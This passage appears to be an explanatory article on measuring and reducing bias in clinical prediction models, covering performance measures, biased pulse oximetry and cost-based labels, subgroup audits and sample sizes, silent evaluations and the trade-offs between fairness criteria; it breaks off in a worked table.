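# Reducing and monitoring bias in clinical machine learning models, before and after deployment

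## What is bias in a clinical prediction model, and where does it come from?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of a future event, such as a cardiac arrest on the ward or an unplanned return to hospital within a month. Many of these models now use machine learning, in which developers run a procedure that finds patterns in past patients' records instead of writing the rules themselves. Hospitals and insurers use the predictions to decide who gets closer monitoring, an earlier test or extra help at home. People in the field call a model biased when it predicts well for patients overall but poorly for those of a particular race, sex, age or income.

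### From a patient's record to a decision

To build a model that predicts hospital readmission, developers start with training data, which are the records of patients discharged in past years, including their ages, diagnoses, blood results and earlier admissions. Each record also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here, the label is whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. The training procedure adjusts the model until its output fits the labels as closely as possible. For a new patient, the model then produces a risk score, which is the estimated probability of the outcome.

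A risk score affects patients only when someone acts on it. The hospital sets a decision threshold, the risk score at or above which the model flags a patient, and chooses an action for flagged patients. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the action is a nurse's phone call two days after discharge. Here are invented results for 1,000 patients.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
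| Flagged (risk score 20% or more) | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (60 of 150, or 40%). All three depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it to 10%, the model will catch more of the patients who come back, but the nurses will also call more patients who would not have come back anyway.

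AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 readmitted patients and the 900 others make 90,000 pairs. The model flagged only the readmitted patient in 48,600 pairs (60 × 810), which is the right order, and only the other patient in 3,600 (40 × 90), which is the wrong order. In the remaining pairs, both patients are on the same side of the threshold, so we need their individual scores to order them. Without those scores, we know only that the model's AUC is between 0.54 and 0.96.

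A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed risks, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. If the 150 flagged patients had an average score of 40%, the model was well calibrated for them on average, since 60 of them came back. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every risk score keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change, but a patient whose real risk is 30% would now score 15%, fall below the threshold and get no call.

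### Unequal service and unequal illness

Of the same 1,000 patients, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. In group A, 60 people were readmitted (7.5%), and in group B, 40 were (20%). A calibrated model will give group B higher scores on average. This is not a fault in the model, because readmission is more common in group B and a larger share of its members need the call.

Whether the model is biased depends on how well it identifies the patients in each group who need help, which the table above doesn't show. If 36 of the 60 readmitted patients it flagged were from A and 24 were from B, its sensitivity was 60% in both groups. If 44 were from A and 16 were from B, its sensitivity was 73% in A and 40% in B.

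The systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic bias as systematic differences in accuracy or calibration between groups that share a characteristic such as race, sex or age. The word "systematic" excludes gaps that arise by chance in a small sample. But the definition doesn't specify what the model should predict, so it can miss cases where a model predicts its label equally well for everyone but the label means something different in different groups. A wider definition that includes these cases is a systematic difference in how well a model serves groups of patients, whatever label its developers trained it on.

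### Faulty measurements and missing patients

Some bias is in the data before any training starts. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that shines red and infrared light through the skin and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much light the blood absorbs. Skin pigment probably alters the relation between absorption and saturation. According to Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, most reliable oximeters are calibrated on healthy volunteers whose oxygen researchers lower on purpose. Below the lowest level researchers can reach in volunteers, the device extrapolates, and errors become more likely, especially in highly pigmented skin.

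The dangerous error in pulse oximetry is a reassuring reading when the patient's arterial blood, measured directly, is short of oxygen, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia. The teaching case *The Silent Saboteur* cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of oximeter readings of 92 to 96%. The true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of these cases among Black patients and 3.6% among White patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found a smaller gap in the same direction. It compared 9,023 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings from 1,061 patients, and found occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of pairs from Black children and 5.8% from White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that when a patient's oximeter and arterial readings had recently agreed,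 staff could place some trust in the next normal oximeter reading if the patient was White, but less if the patient was Black.

*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's device, points out that nearly all the recent hospital reports pooled devices from several manufacturers. These figures may therefore not apply to every oximeter, but that matters less here because a prediction model takes its readings from whatever devices the hospital owns. A meta-analysis, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that occult hypoxaemia is likely more common in Black than in White patients, with Asian, Latinx and Indigenous patients probably in between. It finds the evidence on unequal clinical harm insufficient for firm conclusions.

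All of this research tested pulse oximeters, not prediction models, so the effect on a model is an inference, though a short one. If a model receives an oxygen saturation of 94% when the true value is 87%, it will underestimate that patient's risk unless something else in the record reveals the low oxygen. It will make this mistake more often for Black patients.

A model can also do worse for groups with few or no patients in the training data. Training reduces the model's total error, and if only 20 of 1,000 patients belong to a group, predicting their outcomes correctly barely changes that total. The model therefore tends to miss patterns specific to their illness or records. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, from the US health policy organisation KFF, gives the example of diagnostic models that may do worse on darker skin because the training data come mostly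 from lighter-skinned patients.

Geography has a similar effect. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US House committee that developers train most current tools on people who live near academic medical centres in Boston, Rochester and San Francisco (*Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, 2025). He relied on a 2020 analysis, so the locations may have changed since. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, finds that research on bias is also uneven, with the deepest evidence on bias against Black patients and gaps for other groups.

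### The label: when cost stood in for need

Developers often cannot record what they care about, so they train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) made the danger of proxy labels widely known. Outside researchers seldom see inside a commercial algorithm, but this team had its inputs, scores and label, as well as data on the patients' later health.

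The algorithm helped choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, all tools of this kind together covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Staff at the hospital in the study ran the algorithm three times a year to produce a list of patients, Obermeyer recalled in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk score qualified for the programme automatically, and the system prompted primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

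Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, drawn from all the primary care patients the hospital had enrolled in risk-based insurance contracts between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

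The researchers then compared Black and White patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Because the number of diagnoses depends on who gets to see a doctor, the researchers also compared laboratory values and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. The gap in blood sugar control alone was as large as one that earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

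The algorithm did, however, predict cost well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close at the top of the range. Checking calibration against the label, cost, would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong. The problem was that cost reflected need differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending a year than White patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. The study's proposed explanations are difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Because the algorithm predicted cost accurately, a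 Black patient had to be sicker than a White one to get the same score.

Cost was an understandable choice, because saving money was part of the programme's purpose and sicker people do cost more on average. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost figures exist in many data sets and need no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries had also compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

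The study has two estimates of how many places Black patients lost as a result, and later accounts often conflate them. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase measures the size of the disparity, and no working model produced it. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending with the chronic-conditions label, compared with 16.5% with the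 total-cost label.

These results come from one hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias. With an experimental label that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores was 84% smaller.

### What people do with the score

Bias can also come from how people use a model's output. When a flag brings extra help, the model's errors harm the patients it misses, but if an insurer used the same flag to refuse a treatment, the harm would fall on patients flagged wrongly. However accurate the scores are, a nurse who phones flagged patients only during working hours and only in English is less likely to reach those who are at work or don't speak English.

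The 2019 study offers a test of whether clinicians correct a model's mistakes, as many hope they will, because doctors had a say in who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is well within chance, so their figures are also compatible with no correction.

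How much has changed since then is harder to establish. In June 2026 Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress on a KFF podcast, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In written testimony six months earlier, he said that proper evaluation can catch and prevent racial and other biases, but cited reviews finding that many AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration relied on small data sets from a single site, with little information on calibration or bias. He co-founded a company that evaluates such tools, so he has a stake in this remedy. Runquist, writing for hospital leaders in November 2026, says health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

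### The life cycle of a model

Bias can enter or come to light at each stage of a model's development and use. In design, a team chooses the label, the patients to learn from and the action that a flag will trigger. Training fits the model to past records, and testing measures its performance on records it has not seen. In silent evaluation, the hospital then runs the model on live patient data without showing clinicians its output. Duke Health, a US hospital system, next gives the model to a small group of users and compares the results with existing practice before general use begins, as Gadhoumi and colleagues describe. Once a model is in use, its performance may drift as the patients, the records or the care change, so the hospital has to keep measuring it. If performance gets worse, the hospital can adjust the model's risk scores, retrain it or withdraw it.

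## How is a model tested on different patient groups before it goes live?

Before using a model, a hospital can audit it by measuring how well it works for each group of patients, which researchers call subgroup evaluation. The audit team first names the decision that the model will inform and the type of error that would do more harm. It then chooses the groups and a performance measure, runs the model on the hospital's own records, and reports each group's result with its uncertainty. Finally, it runs a silent evaluation, in which the model makes predictions on live data but clinicians don't see them. Small groups are usually the hardest to evaluate because the hospital may have too few patients in them to tell whether the model works well.

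### From the decision to the measure

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) chooses the fairness measure based on what staff do with the score. When a readmission model flags a patient, discharge planners arrange support such as an early primary care appointment or nurse visits. A patient the model misses goes home without that support, and an infection or medication problem may go unnoticed. A patient flagged by mistake takes up some of a nurse's time. Missing a patient is the worse error, so the audit should compare the model's sensitivity between groups. The difference in sensitivity between two groups is called the equal opportunity difference.

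For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missing a case is also worse than raising a false alarm. In research on septic shock cited by Roy and colleagues, survival fell by about 7.6% with each hour's delay in effective treatment. But sepsis models run continuously, and staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. A hospital can always raise sensitivity by accepting more alarms, so it should decide how many its staff can answer, set the decision threshold accordingly, and compare sensitivity across patient groups at that threshold.

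An audit of a model that predicts death in hospital should compare calibration across patient groups, meaning how closely predicted risks match observed death rates, because doctors use the predicted risk itself when they discuss intensive care with a family. If the scores are too high for one group, doctors may raise ending treatment with those families too early, even if the model ranks patients correctly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) suggests plotting predicted against observed risk separately for groups named in advance.

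The team should choose the main measure before it sees any results. With several measures and a dozen groups, some gaps will appear by chance, and a model usually can't perform equally across groups on every measure when the outcome is more common in one group.

### Choosing the groups

Researchers mostly test models on the patient groups that their data already identify. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Sex defined the groups in 67% of the studies, race or ethnicity in 64% and age in 36%. Only 8% used insurance and 7% used income. No study used disability or limited English.

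The same researchers interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care about three AI tools and asked whom the tools might harm. For a readmission tool, interviewees named patients who could not read English discharge instructions, patients without stable housing or insurance, and patients from outside Stanford. A developer said that earlier versions had performed worse for frail patients and for people with diabetes or mental illness. Most of these concerns had not been measured, but they give an audit team a better list of groups to check than race and sex alone. The team can test the model on these groups only if the records identify them, and Mahamadou and colleagues note that routine data do not reliably capture language or housing.

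Testing one characteristic at a time can also hide a failure. For example, a model could have a sensitivity of 50% for Black women and White men and 90% for Black men and White women, with 100 readmissions in each of the four groups. Its sensitivity would then be 70% for Black patients, White patients, women and men, so separate audits by race and sex would find no gap.

Testing every combination of patient characteristics is seldom possible. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, and adding four types of insurance makes 160. A team can choose a few combinations in advance for clinical reasons, such as older Black women in an audit of a heart failure model. It can also use a program to search for groups in which the model performs poorly. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses "unfairness trees", which divide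 patients into groups by how far the model's performance differs from its average. A wide search will always find some groups with poor results by chance, so the researchers measured performance again in patients not used in the search. For models that predict death after a heart attack, the results generally replicated, though less consistently for some measures and models.

### How many patients are enough?

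Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the event, so even a large group may give an imprecise estimate. In a group of 1,000 patients with an event rate of 4%, only 40 have the event. If the model flags 28 of them, its sensitivity is 70%. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of events. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 14 points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. Halving that margin takes four times as many events.

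Comparing two groups takes more data still. Suppose the true sensitivity is 70% in one group and 60% in the other, and the hospital wants 80% power, meaning that the audit would detect the gap four times out of five. The number of events needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350.

At a 4% event rate, that is nearly 9,000 patients per group. With 40 events per group, the power is about 16%, so the audit would miss this 10-point gap more than four times out of five.

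When an audit finds no significant gap between patient groups, the groups may simply have been too small to show one. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic patients, so their results apply to the audit method, not to any real population. Across 16 simulated diseases, the largest gap in error rates between age bands averaged 11 percentage points but was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest band had about 30 patients with the outcome, too few to reliably detect a gap under 33 points. When the researchers grouped patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group had three patients with the outcome, and the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, above the possible maximum of 100. They recommend reporting the minimum detectable gap next to every result.

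Real datasets can have too few patients in some subgroups to compare models reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two types of model ranked patients within clinical subgroups, but only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients for the comparison. In the paper's simulations, the usual confidence intervals were also too narrow for groups of fewer than about 100 patients, so intervals for the smallest groups need to be calculated differently.

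Checking calibration also takes many patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. One rule of thumb is to include at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it when drawing a calibration curve. At a 4% event rate, that would mean 5,000 patients in each group being tested. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the number for each model and setting, because precision also depends on how the risk scores are spread.

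When a patient group is too small for a conclusive test, whether the model passes can depend on what the hospital assumes beforehand. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes a model is fair to a group until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes it is unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 65%, and the model flags 28 of a group's 40 patients with the event. Its measured sensitivity is 70%, with one-sided 95% confidence limits of about 58% and 82%. Because 65% lies between those limits, the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist rejects it. The optimist would accept it even if it had flagged only 22 of the 40 (55%).

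### What can a hospital do about small groups?

The simplest remedy is to pool small groups into a larger one. This assumes that the model works about equally well for all of them. If it works badly for Vietnamese patients and well for Japanese patients, a single figure for Asian patients hides the difference.

Shrinkage gives each group its own estimate but pulls it towards the overall average, more strongly when the group is small. Suppose the overall sensitivity is 70%, and in one group the model flagged 20 of the 40 patients who had the event, or 50%. If true sensitivities typically differ from the average by about 5 points, the standard formula gives the group's own result a weight of about one third, and the estimate becomes 64%. If the model had flagged 5 of 10 patients instead, the estimate would be 68%. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average if the groups really are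 similar, but if the model fails one small group badly, it hides most of the failure.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) applies a related idea to combined groups. It estimates how performance varies with patients' characteristics across the whole data set, then uses that pattern to estimate performance in groups of fewer than 25 people. This works if the pattern also holds in the combined group. In the example of Black women above, a pattern based on race and sex separately would predict 70% for everyone. The method includes tests of whether the pattern fits, but those tests also need data. For groups with little data, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes Bayesian estimates that show how uncertain each result is.

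A hospital can also collect data for longer. If it sees 1,000 patients from a group each year and 4% of them have the event, it needs nearly nine years to reach 350 events. Using all nine years assumes that patients, records and care have stayed much the same. Combining data from several hospitals is faster, but assumes that the model performs similarly in all of them.

If none of this is enough, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling the group "unresolved" rather than passing the model. A team that suspects harm can look for other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how staff make the decision. Auditors of the cost-based algorithm described earlier could have questioned its label without a significance test.

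### An audit at one health system

UC Davis Health in California audited a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which a team of health equity, data and clinical staff developed over two years. Care managers review patients with a risk score of 60% or more and decide with the primary care clinician whether to offer help. The health system based that threshold on how many patients its staff could contact.

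The audit compared 114,311 patients' scores from 2020–21 with what happened to them over the following year. These are some of its results for unplanned hospital stays, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Patients | Patients with a stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68,061 | 2,989 | 39.2% (37.5–41.0) | 20.1% |
| Black | 6,207 | 550 | 51.1% (46.8–55.3) | 33.5% |
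| Hispanic | 15,806 | 773 | 35.1% (31.7–38.5) | 25.2% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 15,172 | 546 | 30.0% (26.2–34.1) | 20.5% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 415 | 25 | 48.0% (27.8–68.7) | 27.3% |
| Least healthy neighbourhoods | 28,675 | 1,984 | 46.2% (44.0–48.4) | 26.0% |
| Healthiest neighbourhoods | 28,418 | 846 | 27.1% (24.1–30.2) | 17.9% |

The model had the same AUC, 0.781, for White patients and for Asian American or Pacific Islander patients. But among patients who later had a stay, it flagged 39% of the White patients and only 30% of the Asian American or Pacific Islander patients. An audit that reported only AUC would have missed this gap. The interval for American Indian or Alaska Native patients is so wide that the model could perform better or worse for them than for any other racial group in the table.

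The developers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so its scores were far too high for everyone, though less so for Black and Hispanic patients. Gupta and colleagues describe this difference in one place as slightly better calibration and in another as underprediction relative to White patients, and both are correct. The relative underprediction matters more for care managers who rank patients by score, because a Black patient was more likely to need a hospital stay than a White patient with the same score. Among patients who had a stay, the model still flagged a larger share of Black patients than White patients, probably because stays were twice as common among Black patients and more of them scored above the threshold.

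Gupta and colleagues attribute the underprediction for Asian American or Pacific Islander patients partly to the group's small size. This explanation is doubtful because the group was more than twice as large as the Black group. The health system kept its threshold and changed its outreach, for example by calling patients at different times of the month. The study measured the model's performance but did not measure whether these changes got help to more people.

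The audit also left out 31,470 patients, 21.6% of the total, because their risk score, gender, race or neighbourhood was missing. The team found no substantive differences between these patients and those included. But neighbourhood was missing when a patient had no address on file, and some of the patients without one may have been homeless.

### The same models in different hospitals

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, with 1.9 million discharges in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida from 2016 to 2019. The study tested two scoring systems that hospitals commonly use, the LACE index and the HOSPITAL score, but left two blood results out of the HOSPITAL score because the data lacked them. It also tested a model from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health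 insurance, both as published and after retraining on half of the relevant discharges in each state. The table shows sensitivity, calculated as one minus the study's false negative rate.

| Model | Maryland: White | Maryland: Black | Florida: White | Florida: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 28% | 37% | 29% | 40% |
| HOSPITAL (modified) | 25% | 31% | 29% | 41% |
| CMS, as published | 66% | 76% | 53% | 72% |
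| CMS, retrained | 69% | 74% | 59% | 72% |

Every model missed a larger share of readmissions among White patients and wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who were not readmitted. Wang and colleagues warn against taking these results as a reason to move support from Black patients to White patients, because the Black patients had more chronic illness. Some of the Black patients who seemed to be wrongly flagged may have needed hospital care but not received it.

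Retraining on local data raised the CMS model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.74 in Maryland and from 0.65 to 0.69 in Florida. It also roughly halved the gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients in Maryland and narrowed it by nearly a third in Florida.

Gaps also varied between hospitals in the same state. They tended to shrink as the share of Black patients rose, and for two of the models they reversed in Florida hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black. A hospital therefore cannot rely on even an audit of millions of discharges to learn which of its own patients the model will miss.

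### Why the developer's results are not enough

A model's test results on its developer's patients may not hold for patients elsewhere. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) tested a Stanford model that predicts which surgical patients will still be receiving opioid prescriptions three to six months after an operation. On 8,301 Stanford patients, the AUC was 0.74, with no significant differences between groups. On 397,150 patients of the US veterans' health system, where prolonged opioid use was more than twice as common (34% against 15%), the AUC fell to 0.70 and differed between groups. It was 0.68 for patients who had not taken opioids in the year before surgery and 0.63 for those who had, and 0.70 for non-Hispanic patients and 0.68 for Hispanic patients.

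Some of these gaps may have existed at Stanford too but gone undetected, since a 2-point difference is much harder to detect among 8,301 patients than among 397,150. Either way, the developer's finding of equal performance did not hold in the new setting. The model also underestimated many risks for veterans who had taken opioids before. Retraining on veterans' data raised the overall AUC to 0.82, but the gap between patients with and without earlier opioid use remained.

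*A Review of Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict Persistent Postoperative Opioid Use* describes a similar case. Researchers at DeepMind used the records of veterans, 94% of whom were men, to train a model that predicts kidney injury. When others tested it at a large academic hospital, it performed poorly, especially for women.

### Silent evaluation

A model that performs well on a hospital's past records may not perform as well in live use. A blood result in a past record may have arrived too late for a live model to use, or the live system may store it in a different format. A silent evaluation, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output, can reveal such problems. Hiding the output also keeps the test fair, because staff who act on alerts may prevent some of the events, which makes correct alerts look like false alarms.

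*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value before the model goes live, including for subgroups. The hospital should also count how many alerts the model would have sent, to judge whether staff could respond to them.

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto held back a model that had seemed ready after it failed a silent evaluation. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. It flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped.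 The main cause was that the developers had trained the model on JPEG images and the new images were PNG files. After the team converted them, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model with the new data, and its AUC was 0.91 in a second silent evaluation.

That second evaluation included subgroup results, and Kwong and colleagues took sensitivity above 90% in every group as support for the model's safety. For girls, they report a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But the data included only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls, some of which may have come from the same child. An exact confidence interval for six out of six has a lower limit of 54%. One postal district had no obstructed kidneys, so the team could not calculate sensitivity there.

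Silent evaluations are often too short to show whether a model performs equally well for different patient groups. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent evaluation of a model that predicts children's length of stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The evaluation covered 1,052 admissions. For an outcome that occurs in 4% of admissions, that would mean about 42 events across all groups. A silent evaluation of this size can reveal a broken data feed or an unmanageable number of alerts, but the hospital would still need its past records to compare small groups.

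The way silent trials are run varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running one. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, while far fewer described checking the model's output against what clinicians found in the patients. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international collaboration, Project CANAIRI, is developing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

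## What does a gap between groups, or the lack of one, show?

A gap in sensitivity, like the one between Black and White patients at UC Davis Health, may mean that the model works worse for one group, or it may reflect a difference in how ill the two groups are. To tell which, an audit team has to define fairness and then find out what caused the gap.

### Five fairness criteria

Each common fairness criterion requires some probability to be the same in every group. In the table, Y = 1 means the patient has the outcome, and F = 1 means the model flags the patient. R is the risk score, G is the group, and the vertical bar means "among patients with". The false positive rate, which equals 1 minus specificity, is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags.

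| Criterion | Requirement | Must be equal for every group g |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | The model flags the same share of each group | P(F = 1 ∣ G = g) |
| Equal sensitivity (equal opportunity) | Among patients with the outcome, it flags the same share | P(F = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = g) |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate are both equal | P(F = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = g) and P(F = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = g) |
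| Equal predictive value | Among flagged patients, the same share has the outcome | P(Y = 1 ∣ F = 1, G = g) |
| Calibration within groups | Among patients with risk score r, a share r has the outcome | P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, G = g) = r |

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds to replace the rule that a model should flag the same share of patients in each group. A model can follow that rule by flagging the right patients in one group and the wrong ones in the other. If the outcome is more common in one group, a model that flags exactly the patients who have it will break the rule.

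An advantage of comparing flagging rates is that the result doesn't depend on the label. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, suggest that a measure of this kind might have exposed the cost-based algorithm sooner. But comparing only the overall rates would have misled an auditor. Black patients were 12% of the patients in the study of that algorithm and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the algorithm flagged them more often than White patients. Their disadvantage appears only in a comparison of equally ill patients. Matos and colleagues recommend, with conditions, a criterion that makes this comparison. Conditional statistical parity, as it is called, requires equal flagging rates among patients who are alike in some relevant way, such as their other illnesses.

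### Why a model cannot meet them all

Take a group of N patients with an event rate of p. The model correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. If its positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the false flags by the N × (1 − p) patients without the event gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that if two groups have different event rates, a model with equal predictive value cannot also have equalised odds. Suppose sensitivity is 60% and positive predictive value is 50% in both groups, but the event rates are 10% and 20%. Of 1,000 patients in the lower-risk group, 100 have the event. The model flags 60 of them and 60 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 6.7%. Of 1,000 patients in the higher-risk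 group, it flags 120 of the 200 with the event and 120 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 15%. If sensitivity were instead held at 60% and the false positive rate at 10% in both groups, the positive predictive value would be 40% in the lower-risk group and 60% in the higher-risk group.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants.

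The conflict does not depend on a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered the average score of people with the outcome, m₁, and of people without it, m₀. If the scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its event rate, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. This rearranges to

p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀.

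If the event rates are 10% in one group and 20% in the other, and patients with the event have an average score of 50% in both groups, the other patients must average 5.6% in the first group and 12.5% in the second. Both averages can match across groups only if the event rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). Accepting approximate fairness helps little, since Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the event rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

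When event rates differ between groups, an audit that reports enough fairness criteria will almost always find that the model fails at least one. Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, tested an algorithm for toddlers on five fairness criteria, with mixed results. False positives were more common in advantaged groups, which they say may mean that the algorithm misses autism in minority children. The evidence for this is thin because only 41 of the 213 children in the test set were not autistic, and the false positive rates for all the groups came from those 41.

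### A gap without a fault, and a fault without a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, ask what gaps would remain if a model were as good as its inputs allow, so that more data or better training could not improve it. Such a model gives each patient a score equal to the true share of patients with the same inputs who have the outcome.

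An invented readmission model has one input, whether the record shows an earlier admission. In both groups, 40% of patients with an earlier admission are readmitted, as are 10% of those without one. The model uses these percentages as its risk scores and flags patients who score above 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier admission (flagged) | 100 patients, 40 readmitted | 250 patients, 100 readmitted |
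| No earlier admission (not flagged) | 900 patients, 90 readmitted | 750 patients, 75 readmitted |
| Sensitivity | 31% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 18% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |
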